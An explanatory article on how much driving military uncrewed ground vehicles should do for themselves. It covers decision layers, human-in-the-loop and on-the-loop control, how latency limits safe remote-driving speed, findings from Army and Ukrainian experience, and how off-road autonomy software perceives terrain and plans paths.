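# How far military ground vehicles should drive themselves before a person decides

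## Ground robots and the decisions involved in moving them

An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no one aboard. A person drives it remotely, its software drives it, or the two share the driving. Armies use UGVs to haul supplies, evacuate the wounded, scout, clear mines and, much less often, fight. They range in size from robots that one soldier can carry to full-size trucks.

Most of the current experience comes from Ukraine. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports more than 100,000 frontline missions in 2026 up to 20 August, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 in August alone. Very little of this is combat. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, about 19 in 20 tasks are logistics or evacuation. The United States is moving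 in the same direction, although many American vehicles are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys, according to Croxton (2026) in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*. Peck (2026), in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*, reports plans for trials at Camp Ripley, Minnesota.

Unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) are still mostly operated remotely, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). In remote operation, or teleoperation, a person steers and brakes the vehicle continuously over a communications link. The alternative is self-navigation, in which the vehicle senses the ground, chooses its path and drives to a goal that a person has set.

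Self-navigation depends on an autonomy stack, the software that turns sensor data into a terrain estimate, a path and steering commands. The parts have changed a great deal since *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (National Research Council, 2002) described them, but its division of the stack is still a useful introduction. Perception software builds a map of the surroundings from sensors such as cameras and laser scanners. Navigation software estimates the vehicle's position and tilt, generally by combining satellite positioning, motion sensors and a measure of distance travelled. Planning software picks where to drive, and other programs turn the plan into motor commands.

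### One supply run, four layers of decision

Moving a vehicle from one place to another takes four kinds of decision. The mission layer covers where the vehicle goes and why. The route layer covers which way it takes across the map, and the path layer covers local choices, such as which side of a rock to pass. The control layer covers steering and braking. The 2002 committee divided the software in much the same way: a "Mission Planner" picks the destination, a "Navigator" plans the whole trip from a stored map, a "Pilot" plans the trajectory from moment to moment, and separate software drives the motors.

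In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a platoon in a wood needs water, batteries and ammunition, and the nearest supply point is 12 km behind it.

The company commander decides whether to send a vehicle at all. Another platoon may need it more, or the run may be better after dark. The commander can take minutes or hours to decide, since a vehicle that has not left is in no new danger. The commander may also have to decide again halfway through the run, if the platoon moves or somebody is wounded and the vehicle has to turn round.

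The next decision is the route. Suppose a vehicle can take either 12 km of road that enemy drones watch or 15 km of farm tracks under trees. At 10 km/h the road takes 72 minutes and the tracks take 90, so staying under cover adds 18 minutes. A commander or operator can draw the route on the map, or software can propose one. *ARGUS* (Soares and Grilo, 2025) describes a planning tool of the same name that takes in terrain data, intelligence on threats and the commander's priorities, and produces routes that balance the mission's aims against the risks. An exercise with the Portuguese Army showed that UGV control systems could load and use those routes, but not whether the routes were good. *PATH* (2026), a paper on helping remote drivers judge terrain, points out that a cautious operator may find the route an algorithm rates best unacceptable. Better software will not remove this difficulty,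 because someone still has to judge how many minutes a given chance of ambush is worth.

There is time for that before departure. If the vehicle reaches a downed bridge during the run, it can stop and wait for a new route, but the route has to come within minutes because a stationary vehicle is a target.

Four kilometres into the route, a fallen tree blocks half the track, with a ditch on one side and soft ground on the other. Either a remote operator or the autonomy stack can make this path decision. If the tree first comes into view 25 m ahead, a vehicle travelling at 10 km/h reaches it in 9 seconds, and one travelling at 40 km/h reaches it in just over 2. Braking gives more time to decide, but the vehicle loses speed.

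People are not always the better judges here. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Making Unmanned Ground Vehicles Operate More Autonomously*, a 2011 trade article, tells of operators who kept trying to steer a robot through a door in a radioactive site. On video the door looked wide enough. The robot's software kept blocking the move, and a three-dimensional map eventually showed that the door was too narrow. (The story comes from an executive of a company that sold robot software, so it is an illustration and not much more.)

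Control decisions must be made too quickly for discussion. In a tenth of a second the vehicle travels 28 cm at 10 km/h and 1.1 m at 40 km/h, and a wheel that slips on a bank needs correcting in about that time. A remote driver can make the correction if the link is fast and the vehicle is slow, and onboard software can make it without a link.

### The four classes of 2002

The same American committee sorted UGVs into four classes, which are mainly of historical interest. The National Academies' *Operational and Technical Requirements*, the chapter that sets them out, explains that the committee could find no specific Army requirements for such vehicles, so it made up the classes and an example of each to have something to measure the technology against.

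In the teleoperated class, the operator does all the thinking. The example was "Searcher", a robot light enough for one soldier to carry. A dedicated operator would control it continuously as it went through buildings and tunnels.

The semiautonomous class had two types of vehicle. A follower drives along a trail of electronic "breadcrumbs" that a person or another vehicle has left, and its software picks the route between markers. A preceder goes ahead of its controller onto new ground and calls for help only occasionally. The example for this class, "Donkey", is the closest of the four to today's supply robots. It would carry at least 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) over a round trip of at least 50 km. It would follow paths that a human had already marked, but could leave them by up to 1 km to get around debris.

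A platform-centric autonomous vehicle had to travel from A to B, a distance of a few kilometres to a hundred, without human help. It also had to survive hostile surroundings about as well as a crewed vehicle on the same job. The committee's test was that an unarmed person should not be able to disable it by throwing a blanket over its sensors. "Wingman", the example for this class, would accompany a crewed combat vehicle. Network-centric vehicles also had to exchange information and take orders over a military network. Their example, "Hunter-Killer", was a team of at least ten armed vehicles that could lie in ambush for 30 days.

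The committee also scored how heavily each class relied on various technologies, from 0 to 5. The scores for communications, from the least autonomous class to the most, were 5, 3, 3 and 5. The most autonomous class relied on communications as much as the least autonomous one because much of its value came from sharing what it detected.

Most of this was far off in 2002. The committee found no evidence that the perception software then available could support a militarily significant cross-country drive at useful speeds. The US defence research agency DARPA has since worked on this gap in its RACER programme. Twenty-four years later, most vehicles in the field still belong to the first class. Work on followers has reached trucks. The US Army began fitting Palletized Load System trucks with robotic kits in 2017 (Luber and Navas, 2025, *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned*), and that work has since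 moved towards commercial purchase.

### In the loop, on the loop

Most discussions of military robots use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop", often loosely. A person is in the loop when the vehicle waits for their command or approval before acting. A person is on the loop when the vehicle acts without waiting, while they watch and can stop or redirect it. The difference matters when the operator is hit, distracted or cut off, because the vehicle will still carry out on-the-loop actions but not in-the-loop ones.

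*Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper on terrain assessment for remotely driven robots, calls the second arrangement "supervised autonomy". Operators set the objectives, and the system drives and requests human input only when necessary.

Being on the loop is useful only if the operator has time to intervene. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) holds that an operator can meaningfully intervene only with enough time to take in the information and decide. In the fallen tree example, at 40 km/h, the operator has about two seconds to notice the tree, understand the situation and react, and any delay in the link shortens that time. Someone watching that vehicle with a stop button is on the loop for its route, barely on the loop for its path, and not on the loop in any useful sense for its steering, regardless of how the manual describes their role.

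One vehicle can have both arrangements at once. Wingman would choose its own route within limits while the crewed vehicle's section leader monitored it, but a person would have to approve or reject every request it generated for weapons fire. Decisions to use force have their own rules. A supply vehicle can also combine the two arrangements, driving itself to a river crossing and halting there until someone approves the crossing. The crossing is then a decision point, which is a place or event at which the vehicle may not continue until a person has decided.

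All of this makes a single "level of autonomy" a poor description of a vehicle. Luber and Navas define an autonomous ground vehicle as one that performs "some or all aspects" of its operations without direct human input, which is a reasonable definition and a very wide one. Here are four arrangements, the first three of which exist or could with present tools:

| Layer | Teleoperated robot | Follower truck | Hand-driven UGV on a software-planned route | Donkey, as the committee imagined it |
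|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Route | Person | Driver of the lead truck | Software | Person, with detours by software up to 1 km |
| Path | Person | Software, along the leader's trail | Person | Software |
| Control | Person | Software | Person | Software |

The follower truck and the hand-driven UGV could both be called "semiautonomous", but they delegate opposite things. Software steers the follower truck and would be the cause if it went into a ditch. A remote driver steers the UGV, and could steer it perfectly yet still drive into an ambush. The division of tasks can also change during a mission. Luber and Navas describe reconnaissance vehicles that drive themselves to a vantage point, where a human operator takes over the sensor or weapon.

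### What armies hope to gain, and what they risk

The largest benefit of UGVs is that soldiers stay out of danger. The 2002 committee called this the compelling reason to have them, and Yuliia Trybushna of the Ukrainian maker NUMO Robotics says in The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, "The goal is to lose robots instead of people." But most of that benefit comes from taking the person out of the vehicle, which teleoperation already does. RAND notes that when a remotely driven robot blows up, its operator is not caught in the explosion. Self-navigation adds a smaller benefit. Operators can sit farther back if they don't have to stay within reach of a good link, and a convoy of five follower trucks exposes one driver, while an ordinary convoy exposes at least five.

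Unreliable communication links are a more direct reason to let a vehicle drive itself. Jamming, weather and terrain all interrupt radio. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits how far the vehicle can go, and blast or rough ground can cut it. A vehicle that drives itself can keep moving during a gap in contact. However, putting the necessary computing power on board makes the vehicle more expensive and complex, and putting it elsewhere makes the vehicle depend on a link again.

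Hepworth and colleagues stress the gain in speed. They argue that direct human control gives up the fast decisions that make autonomous systems attractive, and that a commander should instead state an intent and let the machine act within it, as with a human subordinate. But when they compare the principles behind this style of command, they find that mutual trust does not apply to machines and that commander's intent applies only in part, which weakens the analogy. Their argument is a fair one for delegating path and control but a much weaker one for delegating the mission.

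There is little evidence that ground robots need fewer operators. The committee feared that without progress in the software each UGV would need four or more people to operate and maintain it, and thought that one person per vehicle was likely only from 2025 onwards. Its imagined Donkeys needed three people for a team of up to twelve, about a sixteenth as many people per vehicle. RAND concluded in 2026 that remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the number of personnel.

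Three kinds of harm weigh against these gains. The first is the loss of vehicles, which Ukrainian units accept at a level that would surprise most peacetime armies. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him were destroyed, and the seventh brought him out. An army whose robots are scarce and expensive cannot risk them so freely.

The second is harm to bystanders or friendly troops. Donkey's rules show how this could happen even with no fault in the driving. It would slow down near known friendly positions and speed away from people wherever planners expected no friendly troops. If the planners were wrong, the loaded vehicle would accelerate when it met a farmer or a patrol that had strayed from its planned position.

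The third is unintended contact with an enemy, which Donkey's 1 km detour illustrates. The software treats the detour as a way round some rubble, but near a front line, a kilometre in the wrong direction can take the vehicle and its cargo into enemy hands or draw attention to the position it was supplying. The path decision has then become a route decision, made without approval from anyone with the authority to make it.

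The balance between these harms and the gains can change within a single trip. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a Ukrainian Bizon robot travelled about 12 km each way to collect a casualty, over a route that commanders thought too mined and exposed for a conventional vehicle. The trip took 12 hours, an average of about 2 km/h if that covers both legs. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact, but the wounded soldier survived. A bad choice of path on the way out can destroy the robot, while on the way back it can also kill the casualty. A commander might therefore sensibly let the software choose the path at a given spot on the way out but require a person to decide at the same spot on the return.

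## How much speed remote driving costs

A safe speed lets a driver stop before hitting an obstacle they have just seen. That speed is lower for a remote driver than for one in the vehicle because of latency, the delay between an event at the vehicle and the arrival of the operator's response. If a fallen tree blocks the route, for example, the camera has to capture it, the link has to carry the picture, the operator has to notice the tree and brake, and the command has to travel back. The vehicle does not start to slow down until the command arrives.

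### Stopping within sight

Let v be the speed in metres per second and t the latency in seconds. The vehicle covers v·t metres before it starts to brake. If it then slows at a steady rate a, it needs another v²/(2a) metres to stop. The two distances together must not exceed d, the distance at which the driver (human or software) first sees the obstacle:

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for v gives the highest safe speed, √(a²t² + 2ad) − a·t. The table lists this speed for braking at 4 m/s², a firm stop on dry ground. All the inputs are illustrative, and anyone setting a real limit should measure their own.

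| Latency | Obstacle seen at 40 m | Ditch seen at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| None (for comparison) | 64 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 0.3 s | 60 km/h | 28 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 46 km/h | 17 km/h |
| 3 s | 34 km/h | 11 km/h |

Software on the vehicle might react in 0.3 s. A remote driver might take 1.5 s with a decent link, and 3 s with a poor link or something else to look at.

Latency reduces the safe speed by a larger proportion when the driver sees the hazard late. Increasing it from 0.3 s to 1.5 s cuts the safe speed by 23% if the obstacle comes into view at 40 m, but by 39% if it comes into view at 10 m. With a 1.5 s delay, the vehicle travels 7 of those 10 metres before the brakes come on. Ditches are especially bad because a camera mounted low on a small robot may not show one until the robot is nearly in it.

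Self-driving software is also limited by how far away it can detect hazards. Even with no latency, a vehicle that detects ditches at 10 m cannot safely exceed 32 km/h. A remote driver with 1.5 s of latency who spots the ditch at 20 m could drive at 29 km/h, slightly faster than software that reacts in 0.3 s but detects it at 10 m. Replacing the driver with software therefore increases speed only if the software detects hazards nearly as early as the driver would. Breaking Defense (2019) described Army self-driving software with a mode for unmapped ground, in which the vehicle explores slowly and cautiously.

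The fallen tree from the supply run came into view at 25 m. At 40 km/h, with 1.5 s of latency, the vehicle needs 32 m to stop, so it hits the tree. At 10 km/h it needs only 5 m. At that speed, a robot can tolerate about 3.2 s of latency even if a ditch comes into view only 10 m away, which helps explain why remote driving works as well as it does for slow supply robots. If mud halves the braking, the 46 km/h in the table drops to 36 km/h.

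### Steering with a delay

The formula covers stopping in a straight line, but latency also makes steering harder. An operator turns the wheel, sees no response and turns it further. By the time the video shows the turn, the vehicle has turned too far, and the operator may then over-correct. *High Latency Unmanned Ground Vehicle Teleoperation Enhancement by Presentation of Estimated Future* (Moniruzzaman, Rassau and colleagues, 2022) describes how such over-corrections can lead to loss of control, a problem that gets worse at higher speeds.

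The link's share of the delay depends on the equipment. In *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs*, Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues put the round trip at about 0.1 s to more than 1 s. The measurements they collect include an average of 0.12 s over a 3G phone network (with peaks above 1 s), about 0.75 s over a satellite link between Washington and California, and 0.88 s for a vehicle that used a slow radio in one direction and a wireless video link in the other. Cameras, video encoders and screens add more. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) measured 0.41 s in their simulator before adding any network delay. The Army Test and Evaluation Command has a standard procedure for measuring a remotely driven vehicle's end-to-end latency, which is the figure to ask a manufacturer for.

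Zheng and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and the Army's ground vehicle research centre, had 19 people drive a simulated military truck along an 810 m track, as fast and as close to the centreline as they could. A round-trip delay of 0.9 s made them about 5% slower to finish and roughly doubled their path error. Dividing the area between path and centreline by the length of the track gives an average error of 0.7 to 0.8 m without the delay and 1.5 to 1.8 m with it. The simulated track was 10 m wide and had shoulders. On a 4 m farm track, a truck 2 m wide has only a metre to spare on each side, so with the delay these drivers would have spent much of the run partly off it.

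The 5% is not a good estimate of how much drivers would slow down if they chose their own speed, because a run counted only if it averaged at least 25 mph (40 km/h), and drivers only had to follow a line, with nothing to stop for. Cole, Crean and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Mobility Performance of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, had seven members of their own research team drive a curving road at delays from 0 to 1 s. Average speed fell and path error rose as the delay grew. Training made the drivers faster, but they also strayed further from the line.

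Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, looked for the delay at which driving performance breaks down. Twenty people steered a simulated car through two lane changes marked with cones, five times at each of seven delays. Path error stayed flat up to 0.3 s, was slightly higher at 0.4 s, and at 0.9 s was nearly four times its value with no delay. Lim and colleagues put the threshold at 0.3 s, but their statistical comparisons support a higher one, since only the delays of 0.5 s and 0.9 s differ clearly from no delay. However, they also report that drivers hit significantly more cones beyond 0.3 s.

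The drivers went faster with the longer delay, covering the measured stretch in 6.6 s when the delay was 0.3 s and 5.7 s when it was 0.5 s. Lim and colleagues interpret this as putting arrival ahead of safety, though each run had a 60-second limit to rule out crawling, which may have hurried people. If soldiers behave the same way, an army cannot count on operators to slow down as the link gets worse. A speed limit that the vehicle applies automatically, based on the delay it measures, would be safer than an instruction to take care.

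Varying delay may be worse than steady delay. In *Mitigating the Effects of Time Lag on Driving Performance* (2009), Davis, Smyth and McDowell found that variation in the lag significantly reduced performance in a simulated driving task. Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference between constant and varying delay, but their delay varied by less than 10% of its average. They contrast this with earlier studies that did find a difference, where the variation was between 30% and 67%. Delay over a radio link among hills or under jamming is unlikely to be as steady as the delay they simulated.

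Software can hide some of the delay. The camera's picture shows where the vehicle was a moment ago, so a predictive display estimates where the vehicle is now and shows the operator that instead. Davis and colleagues found that such a display significantly improved driving with both fixed and variable lag. The best version Zheng and colleagues tested used a simple model of the truck's steering and recovered roughly half of the lost time and accuracy. But a predictive display cannot show an obstacle that has not yet appeared in the delayed picture, so it should help more with steering than with stopping.

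### What the operator sees

A poor picture can lower the safe speed in two ways. The operator takes longer to recognise what is on the screen, which raises t in the stopping formula, and may recognise it only when the vehicle is closer, which lowers d. With 1.5 s of latency, cutting the sight distance from 40 m to 20 m reduces the safe speed from 46 to 29 km/h, even if reaction time stays the same.

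Trautmannsheimer and colleagues summarise a 2022 experiment by Hoffmann and others, who compressed the video by increasing amounts and timed people's reactions. Heavy compression slowed reactions significantly. People began to complain at a milder level of compression, where their reactions were still about as fast as before.

Bad links tend to cause delay and poor video together, so Trautmannsheimer and colleagues varied both. Twenty-five people remotely drove a simulated car past roadworks, pedestrians, a rolling box and other hazards, usually at around 20 km/h. The best condition had no added delay and video at 9,000 kilobits per second. Adding 0.3 s of delay and reducing the video to 2,000 kilobits per second changed average speed by no more than 2 km/h. With the same delay and video at only 500 kilobits per second, average speed was significantly lower. The crash rate was 2.3 times as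 high with 0.3 s of added delay as with 0.1 s, but crashes were so rare that the true effect could be anything from a moderate fall to a sevenfold rise.

They also report that heart rate rose under both longer delay and poorer video, and suggest using it to catch overload before the driving suffers. (Their results also have the interval between heartbeats getting longer, which is hard to square with a faster heart, so this finding needs repeating before anyone builds on it.)

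Better video needs more bandwidth, which vehicles in the same unit have to share. An account from Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst of an Army radio trial for robotic vehicles quotes a participant who was trying to work out how much bandwidth each section could have before combining the sections into platoons.

There is less evidence on field of view, and most of it is soldiers' requests. Zheng and colleagues gave their drivers a picture 55 degrees wide, which is normal for remote driving but much narrower than what a person in the cab can see. In Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues' *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*, soldiers who drove an uncrewed vehicle wanted a wider view or more cameras, and a camera that could pan, tilt and zoom.

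Even drivers inside a vehicle have trouble driving by camera. Route Fifty's *Advanced sensor technology sharpens battlefield picture* (2008) quotes David Randall, an official in the Army's night-vision directorate, on people who drive with a night-vision sensor and end up in a ditch. A remote driver can't feel the vehicle begin to tilt, as those drivers can, and has to notice it on the screen.

### Driving while keeping watch

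Soldiers on the move also have to look out for ambushes and mines, and driving takes attention away from that. In *Secure Mobility and the Autonomous Driver*, McDowell, Nunez and colleagues (2008) gave eleven soldiers a deliberately heavy load. Each controlled a crewed Stryker armoured vehicle and an uncrewed one on a road march, scanned for targets, and planned a reconnaissance route for a third, simulated vehicle. Sometimes the soldier drove the crewed Stryker by hand and sometimes it drove itself. At matched speeds, soldiers reacted faster to targets, did more tasks at once while moving and rated their workload lower when the Stryker drove itself. The software took over driving the vehicle the soldiers were sitting in. A remote driver, who has to work from a screen, might gain more from the same help, but the experiment did not test that.

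Alban and colleagues tested remote driving in the desert at Fort Bliss, Texas, in 2008. Thirteen soldiers trained as tank drivers sat in a moving Stryker and controlled a smaller uncrewed vehicle on a course of about 3.3 km, at no more than 16 km/h. They either drove it entirely by remote control or let it drive itself and took over when necessary. Remote driving was faster, taking 1,004 s (roughly 12 km/h) compared with 1,425 s (roughly 8 km/h) when the vehicle drove itself with soldiers taking over as needed.

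Part of that gap was built into the course. Alban and colleagues set out traffic cones too low for the vehicle's laser scanner to detect, so the soldiers had to step in. They ended up driving for 53% of the time even in the self-driving runs. Software has also improved a great deal since 2008. What the trial does establish is that weak self-navigation can be slower than a person with a joystick and a good link. (The soldiers noticed no latency in the controls.)

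The soldiers gave remote driving nine out of ten and self-driving seven, but said they could not drive remotely and do other tasks properly. All of them would have used the self-driving mode in the field, because it freed them to do things like search the route for bombs. But when the experimenters tested their awareness during the runs with about a dozen questions over the radio, self-driving did not clearly improve the answers. Most of the questions concerned the vehicle itself, such as its heading or last change of course, which somebody steering it already knows. A test of whether they had spotted an enemy would have been more relevant.

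### The Army's robotic combat vehicles

The US Army then tried remote driving on a larger scale. Its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme aimed to put remotely driven vehicles ahead of crewed ones. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, the remote vehicles would scout, to give commanders more time and distance, or take over very dangerous jobs such as breaching obstacles and checking for chemical weapons.

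The first experiment with soldiers lasted a month at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the summer of 2020. Soldiers in two modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlled four robots built on old M113 personnel carriers (Roque, 2020). Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the effort, called it "100% successful because we learned", but nearly any experiment would meet that standard.

The second took place at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2022. The U.S. Army's *1–7 Cav Support Army Senior Leaders With Robotic Vehicles’ Decision Making* (2022) describes it as the largest ground-robot experiment in Army history. Inside Defense reported a plan for a company-sized trial with 18 vehicles: 12 robots, four each of three types, and six control vehicles. That is one crewed vehicle for every two robots, the same ratio as in 2020. Fielding such robots would therefore take some soldiers out of the most exposed positions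 but keep others in control vehicles within radio range of the robots.

Major Cory Wallace, who led the Army's work on requirements for the robots, said they would enter the force in 2028 at the earliest, according to MilitarySpot's *Soldiers stress test the robotic combat vehicles*. The Army halted the programme in 2025.

### Whether to wait for full autonomy

The programme started an argument about whether remotely driven combat vehicles were worth having, which began with a tabletop wargame that the RAND Corporation ran in 2020. In the wargame, which Wallace and Mills describe in *Soggy Boots on Everest and Robotic Warfare*, a rifle company with robotic vehicles and drones attacked an enemy company in a concealed position in the Baltic states in the 2030s.

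The players fought the battle twice. In the first round, they drove the robots remotely with some software assistance. This required a direct line of sight from the control vehicle and no enemy jamming. Each control vehicle could handle only two robots, so the attackers could not mass them against a position. In the second round, the robots moved, found targets and fired without human help, and "never failed to do what the players wanted". As expected, the self-driving force did better.

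David Axe concluded in Forbes in January 2021 that remotely driven vehicles were in some important ways worse than both crewed and self-driving ones, so an army should "go with human beings or self-steering 'bots" rather than compromise on remote driving.

Wallace and Mills replied in March of that year. Both worked on the Army's robotic vehicles, so they had an interest in the answer, but several of their arguments are good. Armies take a long time to learn how to use new equipment. American soldiers had crude night-vision devices in Vietnam but didn't become really good at fighting in the dark until the 1980s and 1990s. Nobody agrees on what "full autonomy" means, so an army that waits for it may find that the standard has changed by the time the software arrives. Driving robots on realistic exercises also gives the software's developers the data they need to improve it. While the army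 waits, soldiers keep doing the dangerous jobs themselves.

They make a weaker case that the vehicles were already useful. They write that live and virtual experiments had proved that robots make a unit deadlier and harder to kill, but they give no figures. They cite Russia's Uran-9 robot tank as one example of a rival pressing ahead, but also say it performed poorly in Syria.

The wargame does not settle the matter for the other side either, because it compared remote driving, including its faults, with imaginary software that had none. The result shows why an army would want such software, but not what the army should do until it exists.

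Experience since then supports fielding remotely driven vehicles early, at least for some jobs. Ukraine already relies on remotely driven robots, though almost entirely for supply and evacuation. A slow robot on a supply run can tolerate a second or two of latency. Axe's objection still applies to attacks by groups of vehicles, which need speed, several robots in the same place and a link that survives jamming. The remotely driven force did badly under those conditions in the wargame.

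The idea of a compromise between the two positions predates the argument. In the *Ad Hoc Study on Human Robot Interface Issues* (Mulgaonkar, Dobbs and colleagues, 2002), the Army Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, concluded that full autonomy would come too late for the Army's plans. It recommended that the Army concentrate on semi-autonomous robots and that soldiers start using the available robots in the field. The letter that commissioned the study had already outlined one semi-autonomous arrangement, in which robots drive themselves through the routine parts of a mission and a person drives them through the critical ones.

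Alban and colleagues tried something close to this at Fort Bliss, where the vehicle had to stop each time a soldier switched from self-driving to remote control. In the areas where soldiers had to leave the planned route to look at something, it stood still for an average of 27 s, against 3 s when they had been driving remotely all along. At the front, the vehicle would be a stationary target during that time. The soldiers asked for a way to take over without stopping.

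## How vehicles drive themselves off road, and how well

A self-driving vehicle does not have to wait for a radio link, but it must still detect hazards early enough to stop. On a paved road, software can do much of this by recognising lanes, cars, signs and people. *RoadRunner* (Frey, Patel and colleagues, 2024) notes that a self-driving car can mostly determine where it can drive by identifying what lies ahead.

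Off road, the look of the ground is often a poor guide to whether a vehicle can drive over it safely. Meng, Hatch and colleagues (2023) note in *TerrainNet* that tall grass looks like an obstacle although a vehicle can drive through it, while a large puddle looks like flat ground and can be dangerous. The grass may also hide a rock big enough to break the suspension. A slope that a vehicle can climb head-on may tip it over if it drives across, and a track that was firm last week may be mud today. There are also no lanes to follow. Stuart Young, who managed DARPA's off-road driving programme, RACER, says in AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles* that even the highest-resolution maps his team could get did not show enough detail. In combat, maps would probably be out of date as well.

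DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020), a call for research proposals, puts the average speed of earlier military software in complex terrain at no more than 2.5 m/s (9 km/h). The soldiers at Fort Bliss drove faster than that by remote control.

### From sensors to steering

Two of the RACER teams, at the University of Washington and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), have published detailed accounts of their software. Both used the same type of vehicle, a two-ton Polaris off-road buggy that DARPA supplied with sensors and computers fitted.

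The sensors include laser scanners (lidar), pairs of stereo cameras, infrared cameras, radar and motion sensors. Together they collect four terabytes of data an hour, according to DARPA's *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal of High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomy* (2022). Lidar measures distance accurately, but its points are sparse far from the vehicle, dust or snow can interfere with it, and an enemy can detect its laser light. Cameras emit no light and capture much more detail, but the distance error of a stereo pair grows with the square of the distance. A pair that is 25 cm out at 10 m would be 1 m out at 20 m. Meng and colleagues built their system to drive on cameras alone, partly for stealth. An army that does the same gives up some accuracy at the distances where early detection matters most.

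Next, the vehicle estimates what the ground is like. Meng and colleagues use a neural network that divides a 51.2 m square centred on the vehicle into 16,384 cells, each 40 cm across. For each cell, it estimates the mix of materials (such as dirt, grass, bush or rock), the lowest and highest points of the ground layer, and the height of anything overhanging. The two ground heights help distinguish a small bush, which the vehicle can flatten, from a large one.

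The network recognizes some materials much better than others. Meng and colleagues score it by overlap, the area where prediction and truth agree divided by the area that either covers. Their best version scored 0.93 for grass, 0.28 for rock and 0.19 for trees. A small object scores poorly even if the network finds it but places it slightly wrong, so 0.28 does not mean that the network misses 72% of rocks. Meng and colleagues acknowledge, however, that it may miss small rocks that could disable the vehicle.

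JPL's network, RoadRunner, estimates the risk of each patch of ground directly, without first identifying the material. Once the vehicle has driven past a place, the recordings from before and after cover that place much more fully than the sensor data from the approach. JPL's older, hand-built software, X-Racer, scores the risk using the fuller data, and RoadRunner is trained to predict that score from the approach data alone. People don't have to label the data by hand, but the network also learns to miss hazards that X-Racer misses. Frey and colleagues give the example of metal wire fences, which lidar fails to detect and image software easily misclassifies.

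RoadRunner roughly halved the error in the risk estimates and cut the processing time from 0.5 s to 0.14 s. If processing were the only delay, and the vehicle braked at 4 m/s² for a hazard detected at 25 m, the stopping formula would give a safe speed of 44 km/h with the old delay and 49 km/h with the new one. Detecting the hazard at 50 m would raise the safe speed more, to 65 km/h even with the old delay. JPL's next version, *RoadRunner M&M* (2024), extends the range of the map. With it, the vehicle completed a 400 m course at up to 12 m/s (43 km/h), though the planner still used X-Racer's map for the ground closest to the vehicle.

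Distant hazards remain difficult to detect. On test data, the original RoadRunner found about 30% of the ground that the hindsight maps showed as hazardous, and about 41% of the ground it marked as hazardous was hazardous in those maps. These figures cover the whole map. The vehicle gets more chances to detect a hazard as it comes closer, but it then has less room to stop.

Neither network measures how soft the ground is. *Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs* (2025) calculates in simulation how far the wheels would sink into different soils and adds a penalty for slope. A real vehicle would need soil values for the calculation, and rain can change them overnight.

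Once it has a terrain estimate, the software works out what each possible movement would cost. On the Washington vehicle, the cost of driving over a given material is multiplied by the square of the speed, because collisions do more damage at higher speeds. Going through the same bush at 10 m/s therefore costs four times as much as at 5 m/s, and the planner will tend to slow down or go round it. Any movement that comes too close to rolling the vehicle over gets a very large penalty. The measure of rollover risk is

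R = |v²κ + g·sin φ| / cos φ

where v is the speed, κ is one divided by the turning radius, g is gravity and φ is the sideways tilt of the ground. The two terms add up when the turn throws the vehicle's weight downhill, and partly cancel out when it throws the weight uphill.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain*, tested this measure by having the vehicle drive in circles of 15 m radius on a 10-degree hill. With their limit of R = 3.4 m/s², the formula allows 26 km/h on flat ground. On the hill it allows 31 km/h at the top of the circle, where the turn pushes the weight uphill, but only 18 km/h at the bottom. A simpler rule used for comparison penalised only tilts above 20 degrees, so it would have allowed any speed on this hill.

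Han and colleagues arrived at the 3.4 limit by starting at 2 and raising it until the safety operator thought the driving had become too risky. Their expert driver went up to about 6, where the vehicle slipped and tilted. In theory, a wheel lifts when R reaches g times half the vehicle's width divided by the height of its centre of gravity. High-stacked cargo lowers that threshold, so a limit tuned on an empty vehicle may be too high for the same vehicle loaded with ammunition.

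The planner then searches for a low-cost path by trial and error. It generates thousands of random variations on the current steering and speed, uses a simple model of the vehicle to predict where each would lead, and adds up the costs along the way. Meng and colleagues' planner tries 3,000 at a time. The planner then averages all the candidates, giving much more weight to those with low costs. In the usual form of this method, a candidate with total cost C gets a weight proportional to e^(−C/λ), where λ sets how strongly the average favours low costs. With λ = 1, three candidates that cost 2, 3 and 10 get 73%, 27% and about 0.02% of the weight. In the fallen-tree example, any candidate that hits the trunk or drops into the ditch has almost no influence on the result.

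Finally, a controller adjusts the throttle and brake to reach the planned speed, correcting for slope and drag, and turns the wheels to the planned angle. The vehicle carries out only the beginning of each plan before a new one replaces it. Han and colleagues' planner runs about 34 times a second and receives a new map about 10 times a second. At 10 m/s, the vehicle gets a new plan about every 30 cm and a new map about every metre. Commands take time to reach the wheels, so each plan starts from where the vehicle will be when the earlier commands have taken effect. The predictive displays for remote drivers work on the same principle.

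Nobody can approve 34 plans a second, so people control this kind of driving in advance by setting the goal, the areas that are out of bounds, and numbers such as the penalty for driving through a bush or the limit on R. Choosing those numbers means deciding how much risk is acceptable, but in these projects engineers and safety operators made that decision while tuning the vehicle.

### Ground the sensors cannot see

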